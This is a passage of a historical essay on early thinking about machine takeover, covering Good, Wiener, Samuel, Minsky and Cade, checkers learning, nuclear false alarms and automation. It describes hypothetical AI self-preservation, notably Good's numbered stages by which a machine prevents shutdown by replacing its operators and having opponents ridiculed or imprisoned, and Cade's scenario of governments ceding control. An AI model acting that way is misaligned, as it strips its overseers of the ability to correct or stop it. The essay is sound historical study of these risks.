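Medicine and other sciences would then make giant strides every month. Machines that were "properly 'motivated'" could also give political and economic advice, which people would need because the cures would cause overpopulation and the robots would cause unemployment. Some people objected that a machine cannot have motives if it feels no pleasure or pain. Good replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might be able to feel.

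Good wanted a single machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves. He called this "a possible route to world government", but in the novel *Colossus*, published four years later, the same event begins a tyranny.

### Why Good was both an optimist and an alarmist

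Good's best-known paper is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, so it could design better ones. He wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be people's last invention, he wrote, provided that it was docile.

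Modern writers often quote this passage as an early warning. Burden et al. reproduce it in full and find a hint of danger in the last clause. But they do not reproduce the paper's opening sentence, which supports building such a machine: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

Good held both views because he thought the machine could bring enormous benefit or enormous harm. He tried, half-seriously, to put a price on it. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", since it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, because the machine might instead make the human race redundant.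 He expected it to create social problems, but thought it might also solve them, along with others "created by microbes and men".

Good doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes on the project. On his figures, that spending would be worthwhile even if the chance of success were only slightly better than one in a billion. By the same arithmetic, a tiny chance of disaster would be reason enough not to build the machine. Good did not draw that conclusion in 1965. He seems to have thought that delay was no safer, because a world without the machine was also dangerous. By 1998 he had changed his mind, and in an autobiographical note he suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should be "extinction".

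He was already more worried by 1970. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, stressed the dangers of ultraintelligent machines as well as their promise. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes his reply to people who thought they could always switch off the power. A clever machine could prevent this in stages:

1. It recommends its own operators and suggests paying them well.
2. It chooses older men, who do not worry about losing their jobs.
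3. It replaces them with robots, so that nobody will switch it off.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".
5. If necessary, it has them imprisoned or executed.

The early stages of a takeover need no force, because they look like sensible advice. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

He thought many human societies had been worse than extinction. If machines without consciousness replaced people, he wrote, the world would contain nobody to enjoy or suffer anything, so its value would be zero. He put the value of those societies below zero because they had kept most of their members in misery.

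Good also argued that people should start an association to consider the effects of an ultraintelligent machine, because they would be so large that even a small chance of one arriving soon mattered. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. Good was a statistician who took small probabilities seriously. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, since no evidence could ever raise a probability of zero.

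### Minsky and Cade in 1966

Minsky made some of the same claims at the end of an article on artificial intelligence in *Scientific American* in September 1966. He wrote that once programs had a real capacity to improve themselves, a rapid process of evolution would begin. He accepted that readers might doubt machines would ever be intelligent, but thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, or that people would always be able to compete with them. He wrote that whether or not people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to", the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change human life.

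Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote this under his own name in a magazine that many scientists read, so it is much better evidence than the 1970 *Life* article. It shows he knew that machines might outgrow human control. The last remark suggests why he did not treat this as an emergency. He was not sure that people should want to stay in charge, which fits Bolter's recollection that some specialists looked forward to a new species.

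In the same year the British writer Maxwell Cade explained how people could lose control to a machine with no bad aims. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes his argument. A nation that spent a fortune on a superhuman machine would want its advice on major decisions. Restricting the machine's data would make the advice worse, but without restrictions the government would in effect hand the country over to the machine's judgement. Since a nation with such an adviser could dominate the others, each would have to surrender control to a machine or submit to a rival that had already done so. Cade expected the process to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth. Lem had imagined the same trap for his parliaments, but Cade offered it as a forecast.

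### Which ideas were missing?

The table shows which of the six claims each man had made by 1970.

| | Machines can surpass people | They can improve themselves | Ability does not bring good aims | People might be unable to stop them | Control could be lost for good | Work on safeguards should start now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes | Partly, with human help | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by destroying all machines |
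| Von Neumann, 1948 to 1949 | No | Yes, in complexity | No | No | No | No |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes | Partly, by talking to each other | No | Partly | Implied | No |
| Good, 1959 to 1970 | Yes | Yes | Assumed, not argued | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cade, 1966 | Yes | No | No | Yes, because of rivalry | Yes | No |
| Minsky, 1966 | Yes | Yes | No | Left open | Left open | No |

Every claim was in print by 1970, but only Good had made them all, and they were spread across several of his publications. Researchers' silence about catastrophe therefore can't be explained simply by saying that nobody had thought of machines that improve themselves and escape control. Minsky, at least, had written about such machines himself.

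A weaker but more plausible claim is that the ideas existed but were so counter-intuitive that most clever people missed them. Good's example was B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, who said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He took Bowden's remark as proof that "highly intelligent people can overlook the 'intelligence explosion'", and found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction.

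Good needed only a few sentences to explain the intelligence explosion, and anyone who read them could follow the reasoning. Difficulty might explain why few people discovered the idea, but not why so few took it up after he published it.

The claim about aims is different because it faced a real difficulty. In 1959 Good proposed giving machines the aim of serving people, and in 1962 he needed them to be "properly 'motivated'", but he did not say how to achieve either. His 1965 proviso was that the machine would explain how to control it if it was docile. This is almost circular, because a docile machine is already under control, and one that is not docile has no reason to explain honestly.

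A machine can know what people want without being built to act on it. This difference looked like a detail in the early 1960s, when the hard problem was getting a machine to understand an ordinary request at all. Good expected people to teach an ultraintelligent machine in ordinary language, with rewards and corrections, much as they teach a child. A machine clever enough to understand what people say would presumably also understand what they mean, so obedience seemed to follow from intelligence. Williamson's 1947 story about robots had shown how badly a kind instruction could turn out, and Wiener warned about literal-minded machines in 1960, but neither of them made the problem part of AI research.

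Later writers filled the gap. Vinge complained that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". A machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This is a vivid comparison, but it still does not explain why the machine would do harm. Burden et al. describe the work of the 2000s and after that tried to supply the reasons, including Bostrom's case that a clever machine could have almost any goal and would resist interference with it. Steve Omohundro had already argued that most goals give a machine reason to protect itself. Good's machine of 1970 works hard to avoid being switched off, but Good never said why it should mind. Burden et al. also describe why two obvious safeguards, a modest goal and an off switch, might fail:

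- Bostrom imagined a machine that must make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. It can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to go on counting, with as much equipment as it can get.
- Nate Soares and colleagues studied a machine with an off switch. If the machine values being switched off too little, it will resist. If it values this too much, it will behave so badly that someone has to press the switch. If it is indifferent, it will take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

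The later arguments for catastrophe assume that a machine chooses whatever action has the highest expected value by its own standards. Burden et al. point out that people do not obviously behave like this and that future machines may not either, so these later arguments have weaknesses too.

The mathematics needed for the argument already existed. Good's 1965 paper discusses the principle of maximising expected utility, but applies it to how a brain or a machine recognises words and other signals. He did not ask what a very capable machine would do if somebody gave it slightly wrong utilities.

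### Did the ideas lack an audience, a name and an institution?

These ideas may have had little influence partly because few people encountered them. Von Neumann's 1949 lectures were not published until 1966, nine years after his death. Turing talked about takeover on the radio but did not develop his remarks into a paper. Good's 1962 essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection that also has chapters on explosive telepathic fields and on encouraging clairvoyance in rats. His 1970 article appeared in a journal of environmental studies, where few AI researchers would have looked.

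Still, researchers and businessmen could both have come across the idea of takeover without searching for it. Good spoke at IBM in 1958, and he based his 1965 paper partly on a talk he gave in January 1963 to the artificial intelligence sessions of a large engineering conference. *The Scientist Speculates* has a chapter by Minsky, and Good's essay in the same book recommends Minsky's survey of the field. Burck opened his 1964 *Fortune* article on artificial intelligence with the age-old fear that people's devices might overwhelm and destroy them, citing the sorcerer's apprentice and *Frankenstein*.

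Good's audience might still have missed the warning because he gave it so little space. The 1965 paper runs to more than fifty pages, most of them about memory, meaning and nerve cells. About four pages define the ultraintelligent machine and consider its value, and the remarks on danger fill only a few lines. A reader who wanted a theory of the brain could easily fail to take those lines seriously, although Good insisted that they seemed to him "very real and urgent".

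The problem also had no name. Good coined memorable terms for the machine and the explosion, but not for the task of keeping the machine safe. Researchers now call much of that task alignment, which means getting a system to act according to the values of a particular person, institution or humanity as a whole. A name lets people look up earlier work and describe themselves as working on the same problem. Without one, Good's docile machine, Wiener's warnings and Williamson's story looked like unrelated curiosities.

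No one started the association that Good proposed in 1970. The first organisation in Burden et al.'s account is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. It originally aimed to build safe advanced AI for the enormous benefits it could bring, much as Good had wanted in 1965, and turned to the dangers only later. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Organisations like these paid people to think about the problem full time, which nobody had done for Good or his readers.

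The lack of an institution may have been as much a result of the founders' silence as a cause of it, since people have to care about a problem before they set up an association to study it. Good was a statistician and had no AI laboratory, but Minsky helped run one of the best in the world and could have asked a student to work on control after he wrote about it in 1966.

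## The argument that a machine does only what it is told

Unlike Minsky, Arthur Samuel explained why he did not work on how to control machines. He thought there was nothing to work on, because a computer does only what people tell it to do. The mathematician Ada Lovelace had made a similar argument in 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, but could not originate anything. Samuel defended a version of this view against Norbert Wiener in *Science* in 1960, in the period's clearest exchange about danger between a founder of AI and a critic.

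### Wiener's case in *Science*

Wiener lectured on the subject at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by saying that ordinary people were wrong to believe that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. They took this belief to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they laughed at Butler's prediction that machines would take over.

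Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built eventually, but they might not do so until after it had finished its work. The machine would only need to be faster than people, not more intelligent. He compared the problem to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react.

A machine that learns is harder to control. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move by a fixed formula, so an opponent who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the formula to favour whatever was associated with winning. Wiener's example was Samuel's own checkers program, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

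Wiener thought that as programs adjusted themselves more, their designers would lose track of many of the steps by which a machine reached its conclusions. He compared these designers to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Likewise, a person beside an off switch may be able to stop a machine but not know when to.

Wiener then gave examples of what might go wrong in the meantime. Someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His more serious example was a machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games and would pursue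 whatever those games counted as victory. If the rules left something out, it might win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about, including national survival.

Wiener also repeated his comparison with slavery. He thought that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions, and that as machines became more capable, the takeover Butler had foreseen would similarly come nearer.

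Wiener advised people who cannot interrupt a machine to be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He also asked scientists to use their full imagination to examine where their new methods might lead. He didn't expect machines to surpass the brain in every respect for a long time. His argument assumed only speed, learning and a badly stated goal, which is much less than Good assumed in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

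Wiener treated the bottle factory and the slave as parts of one problem, although the factory goes wrong because the machine obeys its instructions exactly and the slave is dangerous because he has wishes of his own. Treating them together gave Samuel an opportunity to challenge his argument.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the heart of it, which makes three claims:

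1. A machine is not a genie. It does not work by magic, and it has no will.
2. Apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in.
3. Any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's. Either the programmer specified them in advance, or they follow from rules that the programmer specified.

If all three claims are true, a machine cannot threaten people of its own accord. It can only carry out somebody's wishes, and any harm is that person's doing. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe in magic or else hold that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He kept to this position in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an article for social scientists in which he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

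Some of Samuel's colleagues could not have used this argument, because they accepted one of the two beliefs that he presented as plainly absurd. Burck reported in 1964 that Newell and Simon thought a person was no more and no less determined than a computer, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterward.

Samuel told Burck that programs would one day change their own rules, and even their way of changing them, and that one machine might design a more powerful one. Good expected much the same steps to lead to an intelligence explosion. Samuel was calm about them because he thought people would first have to show the machine how to take each step, which would require a better understanding of intelligence than they had before. He expected human understanding to stay ahead of the machines and keep them under human control. Samuel's checkers program is a fair test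 of his and Wiener's views, because Wiener had used it as his example of a machine escaping control.

### How the checkers program worked

A complete search of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of move, so no computer can try them all. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, continued when a capture was pending, and never went beyond 20.

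The program scored a position by adding up its features, each weighted by importance. The main feature was piece advantage, meaning the program's lead in pieces. Others included mobility, or how freely its pieces could move, and control of the centre of the board.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a one-piece advantage is worth 10 points, each unit of mobility 2 and each unit of centre control 1. The program has three possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each.

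| Move and reply | Piece advantage | Mobility | Centre control | Score | Score after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| A, second reply | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| B, first reply | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B, second reply | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| C, first reply | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C, second reply | −1 | 3 | 0 | −4 | −7 |

Move C could lead to the best position in the table, but a sensible opponent would choose the other reply. The program therefore gives each move the lowest score among the opponent's replies, which is 3 for A, 2 for B and −4 for C, and plays A. Samuel called this procedure "minimax", because the opponent tries to minimise the score while the program tries to maximise it.

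The program learned by comparing its score for a position with the score it calculated later in the game. Suppose a position has a mobility of 3, with a weight of 2, and a centre control of −2, with a weight of 1. The program scores it 6 − 2, or 4. After the next moves, it looks ahead again and calculates a score of −1. The first score was too high, so the program lowers the weight of mobility, which had raised the score, and increases the weight of centre control, which had reduced it. If the new weights are 1 for mobility and 2 for centre control, the earlier position scores 3 − 4, or −1, matching the later score.

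The last column of the table shows the same three moves scored with these new weights. The worst replies now give 0 for A, 4 for B and −7 for C, so the program plays B, although nobody has told it to prefer B to A.

Samuel's real program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, in addition to piece advantage. It kept a running record of errors so that one surprise would not change the weights too much. For practice, it played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed and received Alpha's whenever Alpha proved better. In the first test, the program started with equal weights and played extremely badly. After 28 games, it was approaching the level of what observers called "a better-than-average player".

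### Was its play "put in"?

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that has not been put in is true in one sense. Each move the program makes follows from its instructions and the record of its games, as a theorem follows from axioms, so anyone with both and enough patience could work out every move by hand.

A theorem can still surprise the person who wrote the axioms. Samuel supplied the rules, the goal and a list of features that might matter. The program set how much weight each feature had and whether it counted for or against a position. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point during the first 28 games, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. The program never learned to play conventionally, and its openings were weak, but it played a good middle game.

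The behavior of Samuel's checkers program depended partly on opponents who had written none of its code. Bad play by an opponent often distorted what the early version learned, and Samuel had to change how it learned from apparent successes.

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen these habits in his checkers program, he should have beaten it easily, but for a considerable period it beat him fairly consistently. Wiener admitted that Samuel was not an expert player and could win again after some instruction and practice. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that the program was much improved but still could not outplay checkers masters.

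Samuel told Burck that the program beat him only because of its perfect memory, accuracy and speed. In a few seconds, it could do a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to show that the computer was not superior to people in general. But his explanation supports Wiener's argument about time, because a person who needs years to check an analysis cannot check it before the next move.

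Samuel's experience also casts doubt on his belief that human understanding would always stay ahead, because it shows that people can know how to make a machine learn without knowing what it will learn. He understood the program's way of learning very well, and better than he understood checkers. He had been unable to define some of the ideas that experts use, and he thought that nobody knew enough about the game to draw up an ideal list of features. He included a large number and let the program choose among them, and it became a better player than he was.

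Other AI researchers accepted that computers follow instructions but drew a different conclusion. Minsky granted that computers, in one sense, only follow orders, but added that people can order a machine to search for the answer to a problem they don't know how to solve. Bertram Raphael, who had helped run the Shakey project, agreed in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 2* (1977) that it is literally true that computers do only what they are told, but denied that this puts any real limit on their intelligence.

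### Whose intentions?

Samuel's claim about intentions matters most for safety, and his checkers program supports part of it. He fixed the weight for piece advantage himself because, he said, it was one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. Learning changed the other weights but not that one, so the program did not acquire a goal of its own.

Samuel, one of the founders of AI, also pointed out in a 1959 research paper that if someone reversed the sign of piece advantage, the program would play to lose its pieces, and practice would make it better at losing them. This is a small illustration of the idea that high ability does not give a machine good aims, a part of the modern argument that Good assumed without defending.

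Samuel also met a less obvious version of the problem. A player with two kings against one can win from almost any position. When the program looked ahead from such a position, every move led to a win, so its scoring did not favor the direct route and it could waste time indefinitely. Several early attempts at learning failed for this reason. Samuel solved the problem by moving a position's score slightly closer to zero for each extra move needed to reach it, which made a quick win worth more than a slow one.

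Samuel described another possible failure in a footnote. The learning procedure was meant to make each score agree with the scores that the program would find later in the game. A program could match them perfectly by counting something that never changes, such as the squares on the board, and learn nothing about checkers. He prevented this by forcing the program to include piece advantage in its calculations.

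Wiener's bottle factory fails for the same reason. The machine follows its instructions, but they leave out something that whoever wrote them took for granted. When Samuel wrote about a programmer's "intentions", he did not separate what the programmer writes from what the programmer wants. His argument is reassuring only if the two are the same. In checkers, a mismatch wastes some machine time, and the programmer can correct it and try again. Wiener was worried about nuclear war, where nobody would get a second attempt.

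Samuel had a good answer to Wiener's comparison with slavery, since a slave has wishes of his own and the checkers program had none. But this does not answer the example of the bottle factory, where a machine can ruin its owner without having any wishes.

The same distinction helps with the puzzle that opens Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which reached its publisher five weeks after Samuel's reply appeared. A visitor in the paper is puzzled to hear people call computers both overpowering and slavishly literal. Both can be true of the same machine, since a fast and capable one may overpower people by following a badly stated goal to the letter.

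Wiener developed this side of his argument in *God and Golem, Inc.* He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a magic charm to wish for £200. The money arrives as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener thought automation would carry out instructions just as literally, and wrote that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to. In ordinary life people check their progress and can turn back if they are getting something they do not want. If the machine does all the checking, they may not discover the mistake until the end.

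Samuel did not change his mind. In comments drafted in March 1981, he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). He thought that people who shared Wiener's view did science a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener blamed people too, but he and Samuel disagreed about whether it is enough to know who would be at fault. Samuel could fairly say that no machine had caused a catastrophe by 1981, though the machines of that time were far less capable than the ones that worried Good.

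### The exception that Samuel allowed

Samuel allowed one possible exception, a randomly connected network, or "neural net", trained by reward and punishment. His 1959 paper described this as one of two ways to make a machine learn. He had used the other, more efficient way, which was to design a program for a particular task. He expected the neural net approach to produce general-purpose learning machines eventually, but thought they were a long way off.

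He acknowledged to Burck that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, though he thought it highly unlikely that anyone would build one. Burck estimated that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. But his article gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost only roughly $10 billion at those prices.

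Developers now shape the behaviour of the leading AI systems, which are neural networks, largely through training. If training gives such a network a tendency that nobody wanted, no programmer will have specified that tendency as a goal. This is a problem for Samuel's claim that a machine's apparent intentions are always the programmer's, although he could still say that the training had put the tendency there.

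### The off switch and the question of malice

People who did not trust machines to obey could still hope to switch them off. Wiener objected that people may not realise in time that they should. Good explained in 1970 how a clever machine might prevent people from switching it off, but Wiener's objection also applies to machines that could not do this.

Wiener wanted people to be able to intervene when a machine went wrong. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree. He was less impressed by the fashion for "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought they were useful against dangers people already understood, but of very little value against one that nobody had recognised. His example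 was a remote danger that would exterminate the human race. He did not say what might cause it, but he thought only a very careful study of society would reveal it in time.

Arthur C. Clarke, who later wrote *2001* with Kubrick, offered a different reassurance in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). The book grew out of essays he began writing for *Playboy* in 1961 (Arsov, 2025, *Quotes*). Clarke thought that people who imagined machines as enemies were projecting their own aggression onto them, and that there was no reason to expect malice, a human trait, in a machine.

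This is a good answer to stories in which robots hate their makers, but it does not cover harm done without malice, as in the bottle factory or in "With Folded Hands", where robots smother people with protection. Clarke himself did not think machines without malice would be easy to control. In the chapter "The Obsolescence of Man", quoted in Scrapbox's *Profiles Of The Future / Arthur C. Clarke*, he wrote that even machines less intelligent than people might escape control "by sheer speed of operation". He also saw every reason to expect machines to become much more intelligent than their builders.

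### Surrendering judgement

A milder worry was that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. Wiener emphasised this danger in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview from February 1964. Asked whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he said there was definitely such a danger and that it came essentially from "intellectual laziness". He called robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". If people let machines become smarter than they were, he said, it would be "suicide" rather than assassination by the machines.

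Wiener estimated that people used computers intelligently in only 10% of cases, because many bought a machine to supply intelligence they lacked. He had described another motive, the wish to avoid responsibility, in *God and Golem, Inc.* A firing squad may receive some blanks so that no soldier has to know he killed the prisoner. Wiener expected the official who pushed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way, and a machine that seemed objective would help him do so.

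The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, whether anyone should halt the development of computers. Fano said that a computer might be dangerous in irresponsible hands, but so was a knife, and nobody would think of banning knives. His comparison is a simple version of the argument from obedience and has the same weakness, because a machine with a goal, unlike a knife, may carry on after its owner stops using it.

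Burck discussed the surrender of judgement in his *Fortune* article that October. He drew on David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, who had written about the misuse of computers in *Science*. One of their examples was a computer that plots the route of a new highway from physical measurements. It may ignore how ugly the road will be, and because its answer is neat, people are tempted to skip the question of what they value. They also thought computers encouraged people's existing tendency to escape responsibility.

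The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people, but he was worried because they did not. Society expects a human decision-maker to do the right thing even when something unexpected happens, but people can rely on a computer only in situations that its programmer anticipated. This is much the same literal-mindedness that Wiener described using stories about magic charms.

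Burck agreed that only a fool would ignore these warnings, but he thought competition would protect business, because a company that surrendered its judgement to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter rivals. This argument holds only while managers have better judgement than machines. If the machine's advice is better, companies that follow it will beat those that hesitate, which is how Lem and Cade imagined governments giving up their power. Burck himself wrote that if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, their judgements would be superior too.

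The last danger Johnson and Kobler feared was that military computers would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to decide anything. Competition offered no protection against this. Burck replied that military and computer experts were already studying the problem.

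## Nuclear war and unemployment as the nearer dangers

People may have said little about machine takeover because they had more immediate dangers to worry about. In the early 1960s, nuclear missiles and the computers used to detect them already existed. Military computers that react too fast for their commanders to keep up would be dangerous even if they could not think.

Simon came close to saying this himself. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he complained that the "bogeyman of automation" used up "worrying capacity" that people should save for real problems, such as population, poverty, the bomb and "our own neuroses". He was writing about jobs, but the same reasoning could explain why takeover got little attention:

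1. People can worry about only so much at once.
2. Nuclear weapons could kill them at any time, and everyone knew it.
3. Computers were visibly arriving in factories and offices, where they threatened jobs.
4. A revolt of intelligent machines was only speculation, so few people took it seriously.

There is plenty of evidence that people feared nuclear war and losing their jobs, but it is harder to show that these fears kept them from worrying about catastrophe from AI.

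### The doomsday machine

In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Sungook Hong describes survival as the most crucial problem of the decade. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Bertrand Russell said, "We'll all be dead in a week." A president could recall bombers for two or three hours after sending them to attack, but he had a few minutes to decide whether to launch missiles, and nobody could call them back.

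Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, tried to discuss nuclear war without emotion. He calculated in 1960 that a war with the Soviet Union would kill 40 to 80 million Americans, and argued that the survivors could rebuild quickly if the country prepared. He thought such a war would most likely start by accident, such as through a false alarm or a mechanical fault. He also discussed a "Doomsday Machine", a computerised device that could destroy the Earth. In theory, no enemy would attack a country whose retaliation was automatic and total. Kahn concluded that the machine had no strategic use, but according to Hong, most people took his discussion as a sign that machines alone might start a nuclear war.

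Stanley Kubrick used Kahn as a model for the title character of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and one gets through. The Soviets have secretly built a doomsday machine that will go off by itself if a nuclear bomb hits their country, and they have designed it so that nobody can switch it off.

*Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel and 1964 film, treats a similar accident seriously. In the plot, as Time's *Fact Fiction* summarises it, American radar picks up an unknown aircraft, and bombers fly to their "fail-safe" points, where they will turn back if the alarm is false. The aircraft is an off-course airliner, but a small electronic device has failed, and one squadron flies on towards Moscow. To convince the Soviet leader that this is a mistake, the president promises to destroy New York in return.

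Kahn's doomsday machine could exterminate humanity. The one in Kubrick's film could too, and it had no off switch. Both features appear in arguments about intelligent machines, but a doomsday machine does not need to be intelligent. Someone in 1964 who feared that a machine would end the world was therefore probably thinking of a bomb. In that sense, people already imagined nuclear war where they might otherwise have imagined a takeover by thinking machines.

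The fear also affected everyday life. In Pomona, California, nearby missile test launches opened automatic garage doors, and residents wondered whether opening their garages might launch a missile.

### The false alarm of October 1960

Real warning systems did make mistakes. The best documented early case involved the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars that the US Air Force built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* explains how it worked. Each of the four antennas at Thule in Greenland was 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, and sent out two flat fans of radio waves, one above the other. When an object crossed the fans, the radar measured its position, course and speed. A computer then estimated its path and predicted its landing point to within 300 miles. This would give at least 15 minutes' warning.

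The Thule station began operating at the start of October 1960, and the alarm came within a week:

1. On 5 October the Moon rose over the horizon, in the part of the sky where Soviet missiles would appear.
2. The radar's signals bounced off the Moon, and the echoes showed up in one of the fans.
3. The system identified the echoes as missiles and reported a massive attack to NORAD, the air defence command in Colorado, with a certainty of 99.9 per cent.
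4. However, it did not predict any points of impact.
5. NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, treated the alarm as false.
6. Investigators traced the echoes to the Moon, and engineers improved the way the system filtered its signals.

The 99.9 per cent figure comes from Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, and the detail about missing impact points is from an official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*. Wright notes that in some accounts the officers at headquarters calmly checked the system, while others describe a "sense of panic". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack unlikely.

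The incident was probably less close to war than the percentage suggests. Warnings were mainly for getting bombers into the air, and Wainstein and colleagues point out that commanders could recall bombers after launching them. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but this one came from the Moon, which nobody had considered. The station also didn't yet have its tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms.

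The radar and its computer worked as designed, but the design had left something out. Wiener had warned about this kind of mistake in *Science* five months earlier, using war games as his example. A faulty warning was a more urgent problem than an ultraintelligent machine because it could happen with the equipment of 1960. In September 1961 President Kennedy told the United Nations that everyone lived under a nuclear sword that might fall "by accident or miscalculation or by madness".

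### Wiener and the factory without employees

Wiener had been trying since the 1940s to warn trade unions about automation. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, that a leading corporation had asked him whether to develop automatic controls (available online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, 1949).

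Wiener would have advised the company to build a small, fast, cheap computer and connect it to instruments such as photoelectric cells and thermometers. The computer would use their readings to drive machinery, with feedback from further sensors. Changing the program would adapt the same equipment to another job. He thought this would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", including an automatic assembly line for cars, and that under the existing management of industry the resulting unemployment could "only be disastrous".

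Wiener expected a crisis in ten to twenty years, or mass unemployment within two years if a war took workers into the armed forces. He had refused the company's request, but knew that others would soon have the same idea. He therefore told Reuther that the union could either help make the machines and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea altogether. He would support either choice. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his approaches to the unions never led to the planning he wanted.

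In this forecast, war linked Wiener's two fears. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that he thought a third world war would take enormous numbers of men out of the factories. He expected machines to replace them and, being cheaper, to keep doing the work after the war. The *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* put it more crudely, writing "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will" in an August 1950 story that Afflictor reproduces.

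Mass unemployment did not arrive in the 1950s. In *Automation*, the economist Yale Brozen (1966) called Wiener an amateur social scientist and remarked that Wiener's "decade or more of ruin and despair" was at least 17 years late. Wiener's forecast had depended partly on a world war that never happened, but Brozen was right that Wiener had badly overestimated the speed of the change.

### The automation debate

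Hong writes that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. These figures do not measure job losses, but they help explain why the danger seemed real. In 1963 *Life* photographed a new machine tool, the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. The tool was not a computer and followed instructions on punched paper tape. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) quotes a union official from a factory that had installed one. He expected 60 per cent of his members to lose their jobs unless the working week became shorter.

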